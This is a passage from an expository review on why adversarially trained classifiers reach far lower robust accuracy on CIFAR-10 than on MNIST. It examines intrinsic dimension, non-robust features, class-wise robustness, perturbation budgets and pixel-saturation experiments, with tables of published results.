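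Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, first tested this method on generated images. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 input numbers into an image, and varied only 10 of them. The estimate was about 10, as it should be. They then applied the method to standard datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

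| Neighbours used (k) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 38 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 43 |

The estimate for CIFAR-10 is about twice the one for MNIST, whatever the number of neighbours. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) cites other estimates with a similar ratio, about 14 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10.

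The absolute values of intrinsic dimension estimates depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports eight estimates for the digit 1. Seven are between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth is 84.7. Methods based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, have given estimates of 66 to 152 for individual MNIST digits.

The choice of estimator can even change which dataset has the higher estimated intrinsic dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) compared four versions of an estimator that uses both the distances and the angles between neighbours. Two versions gave 32 to 34 for CIFAR-10 cats and birds, about 20 for the digit 3 and 14 to 15 for the digit 7. Another gave 17.6 for cats and 15.8 for birds, both below its 20.4 for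 the digit 3. Huang et al. suspect that differences in contrast between photographs distort the angles and make those CIFAR-10 estimates too low.

### What intrinsic dimension predicts about robustness

A higher intrinsic dimension d should make training images less useful, because they lie farther from new ones. The typical distance from a new image to the nearest of N training images shrinks as N^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many training images, or about 8,000 times as many if d is 13 and 67 million if d is 26. A network that resists attacks only close to its training images would therefore gain much less from extra data on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

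*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, for well-separated classes, a network whose size is exponential in the data's intrinsic dimension can have low error on new images under attack. This is an upper bound on the size needed, so it doesn't prove that CIFAR-10 requires a much larger network than MNIST.

Pope and colleagues tested whether images with higher intrinsic dimension require more training data. They used BigGAN to generate pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, and controlled the intrinsic dimension by varying 16, 32, 64 or all 128 of BigGAN's input numbers. A network trained to tell the breeds apart needed more images to reach the same test error when the intrinsic dimension was higher. Enlarging the pictures without changing their intrinsic dimension had almost no effect on the number of images needed. Pairs of classes from MNIST,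 SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly followed the same pattern, but the results for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimated intrinsic dimensions suggested.

Those experiments measured errors on unaltered images. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* suggests that accuracy under attack depends on the ratio of input dimension to intrinsic dimension. In its artificial data, the conflict between clean and robust accuracy disappears as this ratio grows. By the estimates it cites, the ratio is 56 for MNIST and 88 for CIFAR-10, which would suggest a smaller conflict on CIFAR-10.

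Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, came closer to a direct test. They studied seven radiology datasets along with MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and turned each into a two-class task. Besides intrinsic dimension, they measured label sharpness, which is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two sampled images with different labels. Networks were easier to attack when label sharpness was higher, and those trained on radiology images were typically the most vulnerable. A small tumour can change a scan's label while leaving most of the image unchanged.

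However, label sharpness depends on class separation, not on how many ways the images vary. The networks also received standard training, so the result doesn't show which datasets benefit most from PGD training.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Classes may also differ in the kind of evidence that identifies them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, studied this with an artificial dataset. Each example belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 and has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

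- The reliable feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is a normally distributed number with a mean of ηy and a variance of 1.

Let p be 0.95, d be 900 and η be 3/√d, or 0.1. The reliable feature gives the correct class 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature is correct only 54% of the time. But averaging all 900 weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√900, or 0.033. The expected value of the average is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

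If an attacker can change each feature by 2η, or 0.2, the attack on an example with y = +1 is to subtract 0.2 from every weak feature. This moves their average from 0.1 to −0.1, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attack moves the reliable feature only from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that uses its sign alone is still correct 95% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both the higher clean accuracy and the higher robust accuracy. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

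δ · p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.95, this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The conflict comes from examples whose reliable feature points to +1 while their weak features point to −1. Without an attacker, these examples come from class −1, in the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong. But an attacker can produce identical examples from class +1 by changing the weak features in the 95% of cases where the reliable feature is right. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must assign some of these examples to −1, so it misclassifies them when an attacker has produced them.

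More training data doesn't remove this limit, though it does remove the one in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. In this setting, adversarial training reduces a linear classifier's weights on the weak features to zero. Clean accuracy then falls from over 99% to 95%, and robust accuracy is also 95%.

### Weak features in CIFAR-10 photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence of similar features in real photographs. They define a feature as any number calculated from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget. They call a useful feature that fails this second test non-robust.

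To find out whether non-robust features help with ordinary classification, they built a new CIFAR-10 training set in three steps:

1. They chose a new class at random for each training image.
2. They changed the image slightly so that an ordinarily trained network assigned it to the new class.
3. They labelled the altered image with that class.

A person looking at this training set would see a dog labelled "ship" or a lorry labelled "frog". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. Training on the original images gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The network must have learned mostly from the small changes, since the visible objects had almost no connection to the labels.

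A small part of that accuracy may come from visible features that the changes slightly strengthened. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues therefore gave all the images of each class the same wrong label. If every dog is labelled "horse", a network that learns what dogs look like will label dogs in the test set as horses. Relying on visible features should then reduce test accuracy, but the network still scored 43.7%.

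They also built a training set that contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until that network's last hidden layer responded as it had to the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had good clean accuracy and some robustness on normal test images. When they used an ordinarily trained network to make the altered images instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

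*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful beyond classification. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. But the comparison between CIFAR-10 and MNIST concerns only classification, and the relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features help with classification on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues ran that experiment only on photographs, so it doesn't show that digits have fewer non-robust features.

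### The cost of discarding weak features

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which suggests that CIFAR-10 networks depend more on weak features. Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss with a smaller CIFAR-10 network than the one in the original experiment:

| Dataset and training budget | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
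|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 98.99% | 92.86% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

At the standard budgets, clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MNIST and 12.6 on CIFAR-10. Even a budget of 2/255 reduced clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than a budget of 0.3 did on MNIST.

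A digit's strokes are nearly white on a nearly black background, so they survive an attack. They also identify the digit almost every time, so a network that ignores everything else loses little accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw a simple form of this in a linear classifier trained to tell 5s from 7s. After adversarial training, it gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the size of the allowed perturbation. Photographs have no equally dependable feature. An animal's outline survives small changes to the pixels but may not distinguish a cat from a dog. Fine texture may distinguish them, but an attacker can easily alter it.

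The artificial dataset explains the lower clean accuracy better than the low robust accuracy. On that dataset, an attack can't lower the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the reliable feature. The CIFAR-10 network in the table still lost 37.6 points under attack, falling from 79.57% to 41.93%, so it evidently still relied on weak features that an attacker could change.

### Robust accuracy class by class

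If easily confused classes are the problem, robust accuracy should be lowest for classes that resemble one another. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured robust accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. The table gives their results under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, for one network trained with standard PGD and another trained with TRADES.

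| Class | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Lorry | 66.8% | 65.6% |
| Aeroplane | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% |
| All classes | 52.1% | 56.3% |

With PGD training, robust accuracy averaged 66.3% for CIFAR-10's four vehicle classes and 42.8% for its six animal classes. Tian and colleagues found that cars were the most robust class and cats the least under all four training methods and all five attacks they tried. On MNIST, robust accuracy differed by only 6 percentage points between the most and least robust digits.

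The number of training images can't explain these differences, because every CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, also found cats much more vulnerable than other classes. Classes differed after ordinary training too, but adversarial training tended to widen the differences. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training raises clean error more for classes that already have more errors, such as cats and dogs, and reduces their errors under attack less. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), cats and deer were the most vulnerable.

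Attacks on animal images usually make the network mistake one animal for another. In one test, Tian and colleagues attacked 1,000 cat images, and the network still classified 262 correctly. It labeled 641 as other animals (254 dogs, 139 frogs, 113 deer, 82 birds and 53 horses) and 97 as vehicles.

To test whether confusion with dogs caused the low robust accuracy on cats, Tian and colleagues removed the dog class and retrained a network. Of the 200 cat images that had been misclassified as dogs under attack, the retrained network withstood attacks on 119, equivalent to about 12 points of robust accuracy on cats. The other 81 remained vulnerable.

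Robustness on cats also trades off against robustness on dogs when a model is trained on both classes. TRADES has a setting that controls how strongly training favours robustness. When Tian and colleagues reduced it for dogs alone, from 6 to 0.5, errors mostly moved from cats to dogs, with robust accuracy rising from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and falling from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs.

Varied backgrounds also seem to make photographs harder to defend. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat images most resistant to attack had plain white backgrounds, so they replaced the background of every cat test image with white. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. This suggests that MNIST's uniform background makes its images easier to defend.

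The interest in backgrounds came from an earlier experiment on MNIST, which gave the digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour. Under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background, although the colours had almost no effect on accuracy after ordinary training. The attack budget was 0.5, enough to turn any image grey, so the experiment shows which digits the network confused but not how robust it would be at the standard budget.

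### How much of the shortfall the confusable classes carry

Birds, cats, deer and dogs make up 40% of the CIFAR-10 test set and account for 54% of the PGD-trained network's errors under attack. If these four classes were as robust as the average of the other six, overall robust accuracy would rise from 52% to about 64%. That would close less than a third of the 37-point gap with MNIST, where robust accuracy is 89.3%. Even cars, the most robust class, are almost 18 points below the MNIST figure.

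The easily confused animal classes therefore lower the CIFAR-10 score substantially, but most of the shortfall remains in the other classes. Attacks also often make models misclassify cars as lorries and aeroplanes as ships, so this calculation may understate the effect of similar classes.

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, tested the effect of class labels while keeping the photographs the same. They chose one CIFAR-10 class and trained networks to separate it from the rest, with the other nine classes either merged under a single label or divided among several. At test time, they evaluated every network on the same task of classifying whether an image belonged to the chosen class. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

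Networks trained with more labels were less robust, even though their clean accuracy was slightly higher. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference to robustness, but reducing it to four or two improved it significantly. Finer distinctions between classes can therefore lower robustness without making ordinary classification harder. However, MNIST has ten classes, as CIFAR-10 does, so the number of labels alone cannot explain its higher robust accuracy.

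### Measures of complexity that disagree

The main objection to this explanation is that "complexity" can mean intrinsic dimension, the distance between differently labelled images, the number of classes or a network's reliance on weak features. These measures may rank datasets differently, and researchers have not shown that any of them predicts how robust accuracy after adversarial training varies across datasets.

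Intrinsic dimension ranks MNIST and CIFAR-10 as expected but doesn't match robust accuracy in other comparisons. Pope and colleagues estimated a slightly lower dimension for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, yet in the experiments of Rice and colleagues the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about half that on CIFAR-10. The dimension estimates don't use labels, so they don't reflect that CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. SVHN's estimate is about halfway between those for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was almost as low as CIFAR-10's.

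Within CIFAR-10, too, dimension poorly predicts which classes are vulnerable. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* gives nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension of 21 for cats and 23 for trucks, yet trucks were more than twice as robust as cats in Tian and colleagues' experiment.

Shafahi and colleagues used "complexity" to mean how thinly a class is spread through the space of possible images, but did not measure this spread separately to test whether it predicted their results for enlarged MNIST and CIFAR-10. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) compared MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and singled out two other properties, input size and image contrast. With only five datasets that differ in many ways, several properties can appear to explain the same ranking.

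Properties of the images also cannot determine robust accuracy by themselves, because networks vary so much on the same photographs. The CIFAR-10 networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* range from 0% to more than 70% robust accuracy. The images' intrinsic dimension is the same for all of them, but the set of inputs that each network confidently assigns to a class differs. That set has an effective dimension of about 3,060 for an ordinarily trained network and about 250 for the most robust ones. By the same measure, the photographs in a class have a dimension of about 10.

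## Unequal perturbation budgets as the cause

The fifth explanation is that the two robust accuracies come from tests of different difficulty. Researchers chose the perturbation budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, by convention, and the same change to a pixel can matter much more on one dataset than on the other. If the tests do differ in difficulty, the size of the gap depends partly on the chosen budgets.

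### Where the budgets came from

Mądry and colleagues wrote that the permitted changes should reflect how similar two images look. They took the ℓ∞ norm from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had attacked digits with a budget of 0.25. They stated their own budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, without deriving them from any measurement of the two datasets.

Tsipras and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, soon afterward kept 0.3 as their usual budget for MNIST but chose 4/255 for CIFAR-10. To produce visible changes, they used 0.125 on CIFAR-10, about four times the standard 8/255, and the standard 0.3 on MNIST. They noted that changes of this size could alter an image's true class.

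In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and colleagues advise researchers to justify their perturbation budgets, because a suitable size may vary greatly between tasks. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets the budget by a rule instead of by convention, raising it from zero until a normally trained network's accuracy falls below 1%.

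*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reports that its strongest attacks left an ordinary MNIST network with 2.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.11 and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 5.4% at 3/255. If accuracy kept falling at a similar pace as the budgets grew, this rule would set them at about 0.12 or 0.13 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10. The ratio between them would be about eight, not far from the standard 9.6.

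By that measure, 0.3 and 8/255 are about equally demanding. But the measure is based on how fragile ordinary networks are, and whatever makes CIFAR-10 hard to defend may also make its ordinary networks fragile. Budgets matched this way could therefore already reflect part of the difference between the datasets.

### Accuracy at other budgets

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that accuracy at a single perturbation budget may not reflect a network's full behaviour, and recommends plotting accuracy against the budget.

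Croce and Hein's measurements give several points on this curve for each dataset. The table shows the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached on the first 1,000 test images. The MNIST network is the one the MIT group released. The CIFAR-10 network is a smaller one that Croce and Hein trained with PGD, so its accuracy at 8/255 is well below the 44% of the MIT group's network.

| MNIST budget | Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 budget | Robust accuracy |
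|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.7% | 2/255 | 65.5% |
| 0.25 | 91.1% | 4/255 | 48.9% |
| 0.3 | 87.2% | 6/255 | 34.6% |
| 0.325 | 64.2% | 8/255 | 23.3% |
| 0.35 | 11.7% | 10/255 | 14.4% |

The MNIST network's robust accuracy falls 6.5 points as the perturbation budget rises from 0.2 to 0.3, then 75.5 points from 0.3 to 0.35. This CIFAR-10 network, like the MIT group's own, has no such sudden drop and loses between 9 and 17 points with each further 2/255.

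The exact size of the gap is therefore sensitive to the MNIST budget. Linear interpolation between the MNIST accuracies at budgets of 0.325 and 0.35 gives 45.8% at about 0.334. If the same MNIST network had been tested at that budget instead of 0.3, it would have done about as well as the original CIFAR-10 network did at 8/255.

But the edge comes from thresholds that the network learned at a training budget of 0.3, and training for a larger budget can move it. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) trained MNIST networks for several budgets and tested them with AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.4, adversarial training gave 67.9% robust accuracy, and a form of certified training, which minimises a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of the loss under one attack, gave 89.6%.

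No training method can make an MNIST classifier robust to a perturbation budget of 0.5, because an attacker can then set every pixel to 0.5, turning every digit into the same grey square. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which is correct for only one of the ten classes, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed roughly 10%.

Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. A score like that can only mean the attack was too weak. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to extend their curves until the attack always succeeds and to check that accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

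With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is 60% of that, and the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 6%. An attacker can reduce the difference between a black pixel and a white one from 1 to 0.4 on MNIST, but only to 0.94 on CIFAR-10.

### The same budget on both datasets

Making the test fairer by giving both attackers the same budget in pixel units widens the gap, because it weakens the MNIST attacker.

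*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports AutoAttack results for adversarially trained seven-layer networks of the same design on both datasets. At the standard budgets, robust accuracy was 93.83% on MNIST and 41.99% on CIFAR-10, a gap of 51.8 points. An MNIST network trained for a budget of 0.1 had 98.97% robust accuracy at that budget. It should do at least as well at 8/255, because every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 0.1. The gap with 8/255 on both datasets should therefore be about 57 points or more.

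Melis and colleagues trained an MNIST network in a way that makes its robustness easier to prove. A verification program then proved that the network correctly classifies 98.53% of the test images under every change of up to 0.1, so a stronger attack within that limit could not lower this figure.

At budgets this small, MNIST networks are largely robust even without adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured 91.9% robust accuracy for the normally trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.03, about twice that of the MIT group's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at almost the same budget.

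Reducing the CIFAR-10 test budget does not close the gap either. At 2/255, a quarter of the standard budget, the CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues used had 72.41% robust accuracy. This is 21 points below their MNIST result at 0.3, a budget 38 times as large. In the original experiment, even with a test budget of zero (unaltered images), the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 87.3%, lower than the MNIST network's 89.3% under attack.

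Measured by straight-line (ℓ2) distance, the standard MNIST budget allows changes 4.8 times as long as the CIFAR-10 budget does. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also trained networks against ℓ2 attacks. Robust accuracy was 98.0% on MNIST at a distance of 0.5 and 61.4% on CIFAR-10 at the shorter distance of 0.28.

### Changes that alter the digit

The more serious objection to the MNIST budget is that it lets an attacker turn one digit into another. The standard test keeps each image's original label, on the assumption that no permitted change alters the correct one, so it counts a prediction of that label as correct even when the image now shows a different digit.

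Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often this can happen. They define the smallest change that alters the true label of an image x as

ε\*(x) = the smallest size of Δ for which people assign x + Δ to a different class

If the budget is larger than the distance ε\*(x), a network that gives the same answer for every permitted perturbation of x must be wrong on some of them. ε\*(x) differs from image to image, so a single budget can be too large for one digit and needlessly small for another.

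To create label-changing images, they took a test digit and searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts that don't change which digit an image shows. They then changed the test digit to resemble that image as closely as the budget allowed. They made 100 altered digits this way at each budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

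Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Budget | Label changed, automatic method | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
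| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a budget of 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on at least the 21% of digits that people relabelled. The standard test would count each of those as a failure, so the classifier's robust accuracy could be at most about 79%. The sample of 100 digits leaves a margin of about eight points either way, but the original network's 89.3% is above even the top of that range. At 0.4, the handmade digits suggest a ceiling of about 12%, so the scores of 67.9% and 89.6% at that budget are weak evidence of whether a network recognises digits as people do.

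Tramèr and colleagues also tested networks on the digits that people had relabelled. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues predicted the new label for none of them, whereas an ordinary network predicted it for 33%. Counting these digits as errors would reduce the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 89.3% to between 68% and 79%, depending on how many of them PGD had already made it misclassify.

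Proving that a network is robust does not help, because the proof covers only the original labels. One MNIST network was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

Networks can learn to keep the same prediction even when the digit has changed, because MNIST images vary so little. The digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the dataset may contain none of the in-between shapes that would expose the mistake. A network can then rely on cues that withstand large changes but do not define the digit. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and remains predictive after pixel changes of 0.4, but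 people do not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage such cues by letting the training attack rotate and shift each digit before changing its pixels. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network did, and high robust accuracy at large budgets became harder to reach. Using a smaller training budget did not fully solve the problem either, since even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on the relabelled digits.

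This problem probably affects the CIFAR-10 score much less. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255, about three times the standard budget, can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 photographs. If the correction applies only to MNIST, the gap shrinks from 43.5 points to between 22 and 33.

### How the gap varies with the budgets

De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained a separate network for each perturbation budget, which makes it possible to compare many pairs of budgets. Their CIFAR-10 network was small, which lowers its scores. Each cell in the table shows how many points higher robust accuracy was on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training.

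| | CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (62.2%) | CIFAR-10 at 4/255 (49.4%) | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (30.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST at 0.1 (97.9%) | 35.7 | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| MNIST at 0.2 (95.5%) | 33.3 | 46.1 | 65.3 |
| MNIST at 0.3 (90.5%) | 28.3 | 41.1 | 60.3 |
| MNIST at 0.4 (67.9%) | 5.7 | 18.5 | 37.7 |

The gap can be almost any size from 6 to 68 points depending on the budgets, but MNIST has the higher robust accuracy in all twelve pairs. The budgets suggested by the 1% rule, about 0.12 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10, would give a gap of 46 to 49 points. Budgets can therefore explain the size of the published gap, 43.5 points, but not why CIFAR-10 has the lower score. To reverse the order by raising the MNIST budget, researchers would have to go beyond 0.4 and towards 0.5, where the attacker can erase the digit.

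## What happens when pixel values change and the task does not

Researchers can change the pixel values of a dataset's images without changing what they show, then train and attack new networks on the altered images. The number of values per image, the number of training images and the classes stay the same, so robust accuracy should barely change if one of these three alone caused the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. It could change a great deal if the cause is the pixel values or the size of the perturbation budget relative to them.

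In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made MNIST's digits greyer and pushed CIFAR-10's pixel values towards their minimum and maximum. Robust accuracy fell on MNIST and rose on CIFAR-10, while the accuracy of models trained the ordinary way mostly changed little.

### Why a harmless change can affect robustness

Altering every image by a reversible rule does not change the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier can reverse the rule and then classify the original image. It can change the best possible robust accuracy, though. The attacker perturbs the altered image, so reversing the rule also transforms the perturbation and may enlarge it.

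Ding and colleagues illustrated this with points spread evenly over the cube of possible images. If the class depends only on whether one particular value exceeds 0.5, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 succeeds on just 6% or so of the points, as in the earlier example. Now rearrange the points so that the class depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5. A perfect classifier still exists. But the average of 3,072 random values is nearly always within about 0.01 of 0.5, and the attacker can shift it by 0.031 by moving every value the same way. Ding and colleagues proved that the attacker succeeds on at least a share

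1 − 1/(4dε²)

of the points, where d is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is 92%.

They also trained a network on digits rounded to pure black and white, using a method that proves an upper limit on the error under attack. At a budget of 0.3, that limit was 3.00% on the rounded digits and 37.70% on the original digits. Much of the difference reflects the weakness of the method, since Croce and Hein later tested an MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy above 93%, but rounded digits were clearly easier for the method.

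### Greyer digits and starker photographs

Ding and colleagues smoothed MNIST to make it less black and white. They set each pixel to its original value or the average of the pixels in a square around it, whichever was brighter. White strokes stay white, and the black pixels beside them turn grey. If three of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 square are white and the rest are black, a black pixel at the centre becomes 0.33. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise that to 0.63, so a threshold at 0.5 no longer removes the change.

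For CIFAR-10 they used an operation called saturation, which changes each value x to

sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

The saturation level, p, controls how far pixel values are from middle grey (0.5). Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, and an infinite level rounds them. Lower levels pull values towards 0.5. For example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.52 at level 1, 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16.

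For every version of each dataset, Ding and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way and another with PGD, then tested both on the same version. They kept the standard budgets. The MNIST network had the same layers as the one in the original experiment, and the CIFAR-10 network was a somewhat narrower residual network. These are the MNIST results:

| MNIST version | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
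|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, 2 × 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, 3 × 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Smoothed, 5 × 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothed, 8 × 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

The attack used only 40 steps, which is weak for MNIST, so the robust accuracies are probably a few points too high. The trend is still clear. Smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points with ordinary training and robust accuracy by 12 points with PGD training.

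Saturation had a much larger effect on CIFAR-10. The last column of the next table gives the share of test images on which the attack could not change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

| Saturation level | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
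| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| Infinite (rounded) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

(In their main text, Ding and colleagues give 79.7% robust and 80.0% clean accuracy for level 16, which are the detailed table's figures for full rounding.)

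Between the original photographs and level 16, robust accuracy rose by 36 points. An ordinarily trained network lost only 2 points of clean accuracy over the same range, so the photographs kept nearly all the information needed to classify them. The PGD-trained network lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy, falling to 79.9%, almost the same as the 80.3% that an ordinarily trained network reached on fully rounded photographs. That would make sense if the PGD-trained network used only whether each pixel value was above or below 0.5 and ignored the finer differences that let the ordinary network reach 92.9%.

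At level 16 and above, the attack changed hardly any predictions, so nearly all the remaining errors were there before it began. This is clearest with full rounding, where robust accuracy was 98.1% on MNIST and 79.7% on CIFAR-10. The gap was 18.4 points, compared with 51.9 points on the original datasets in the same experiment. Ordinary training left a similar gap in clean accuracy on the rounded images, 18.2 points, so the gap that remains after rounding comes from the ordinary difficulty of recognising animals and vehicles in such crude pictures.

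Smoothing moved MNIST much less in the other direction. Even with 8 × 8 smoothing, MNIST's robust accuracy was almost twice CIFAR-10's, although its perturbation budget was nearly ten times as large. Pixels with no stroke nearby stay black after smoothing, so the digits never came to resemble photographs.

### The same number of images, a smaller shortage

These results bear on the claim that CIFAR-10 has too few training images, because changing the pixel values also changed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. On the original photographs, Ding and colleagues' PGD-trained network had 90.3% robust accuracy on training images and 43.2% on test images, a robust generalisation gap of 47 points. At level 16, the figures were 99.9% and 79.4%, a gap of about 20 points. Ordinary training on fully rounded photographs left a similar gap in clean accuracy, with 99.9% on training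 images and 80.3% on test images.

So 50,000 images can be far too few for robustness with one set of pixel values, yet work almost as well for robustness as for clean accuracy with another. This agrees with the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which a threshold removes robustness's need for extra data. A shortage of images may still make the network fail on ordinary photographs, but how many more it needs depends on the pixel values.

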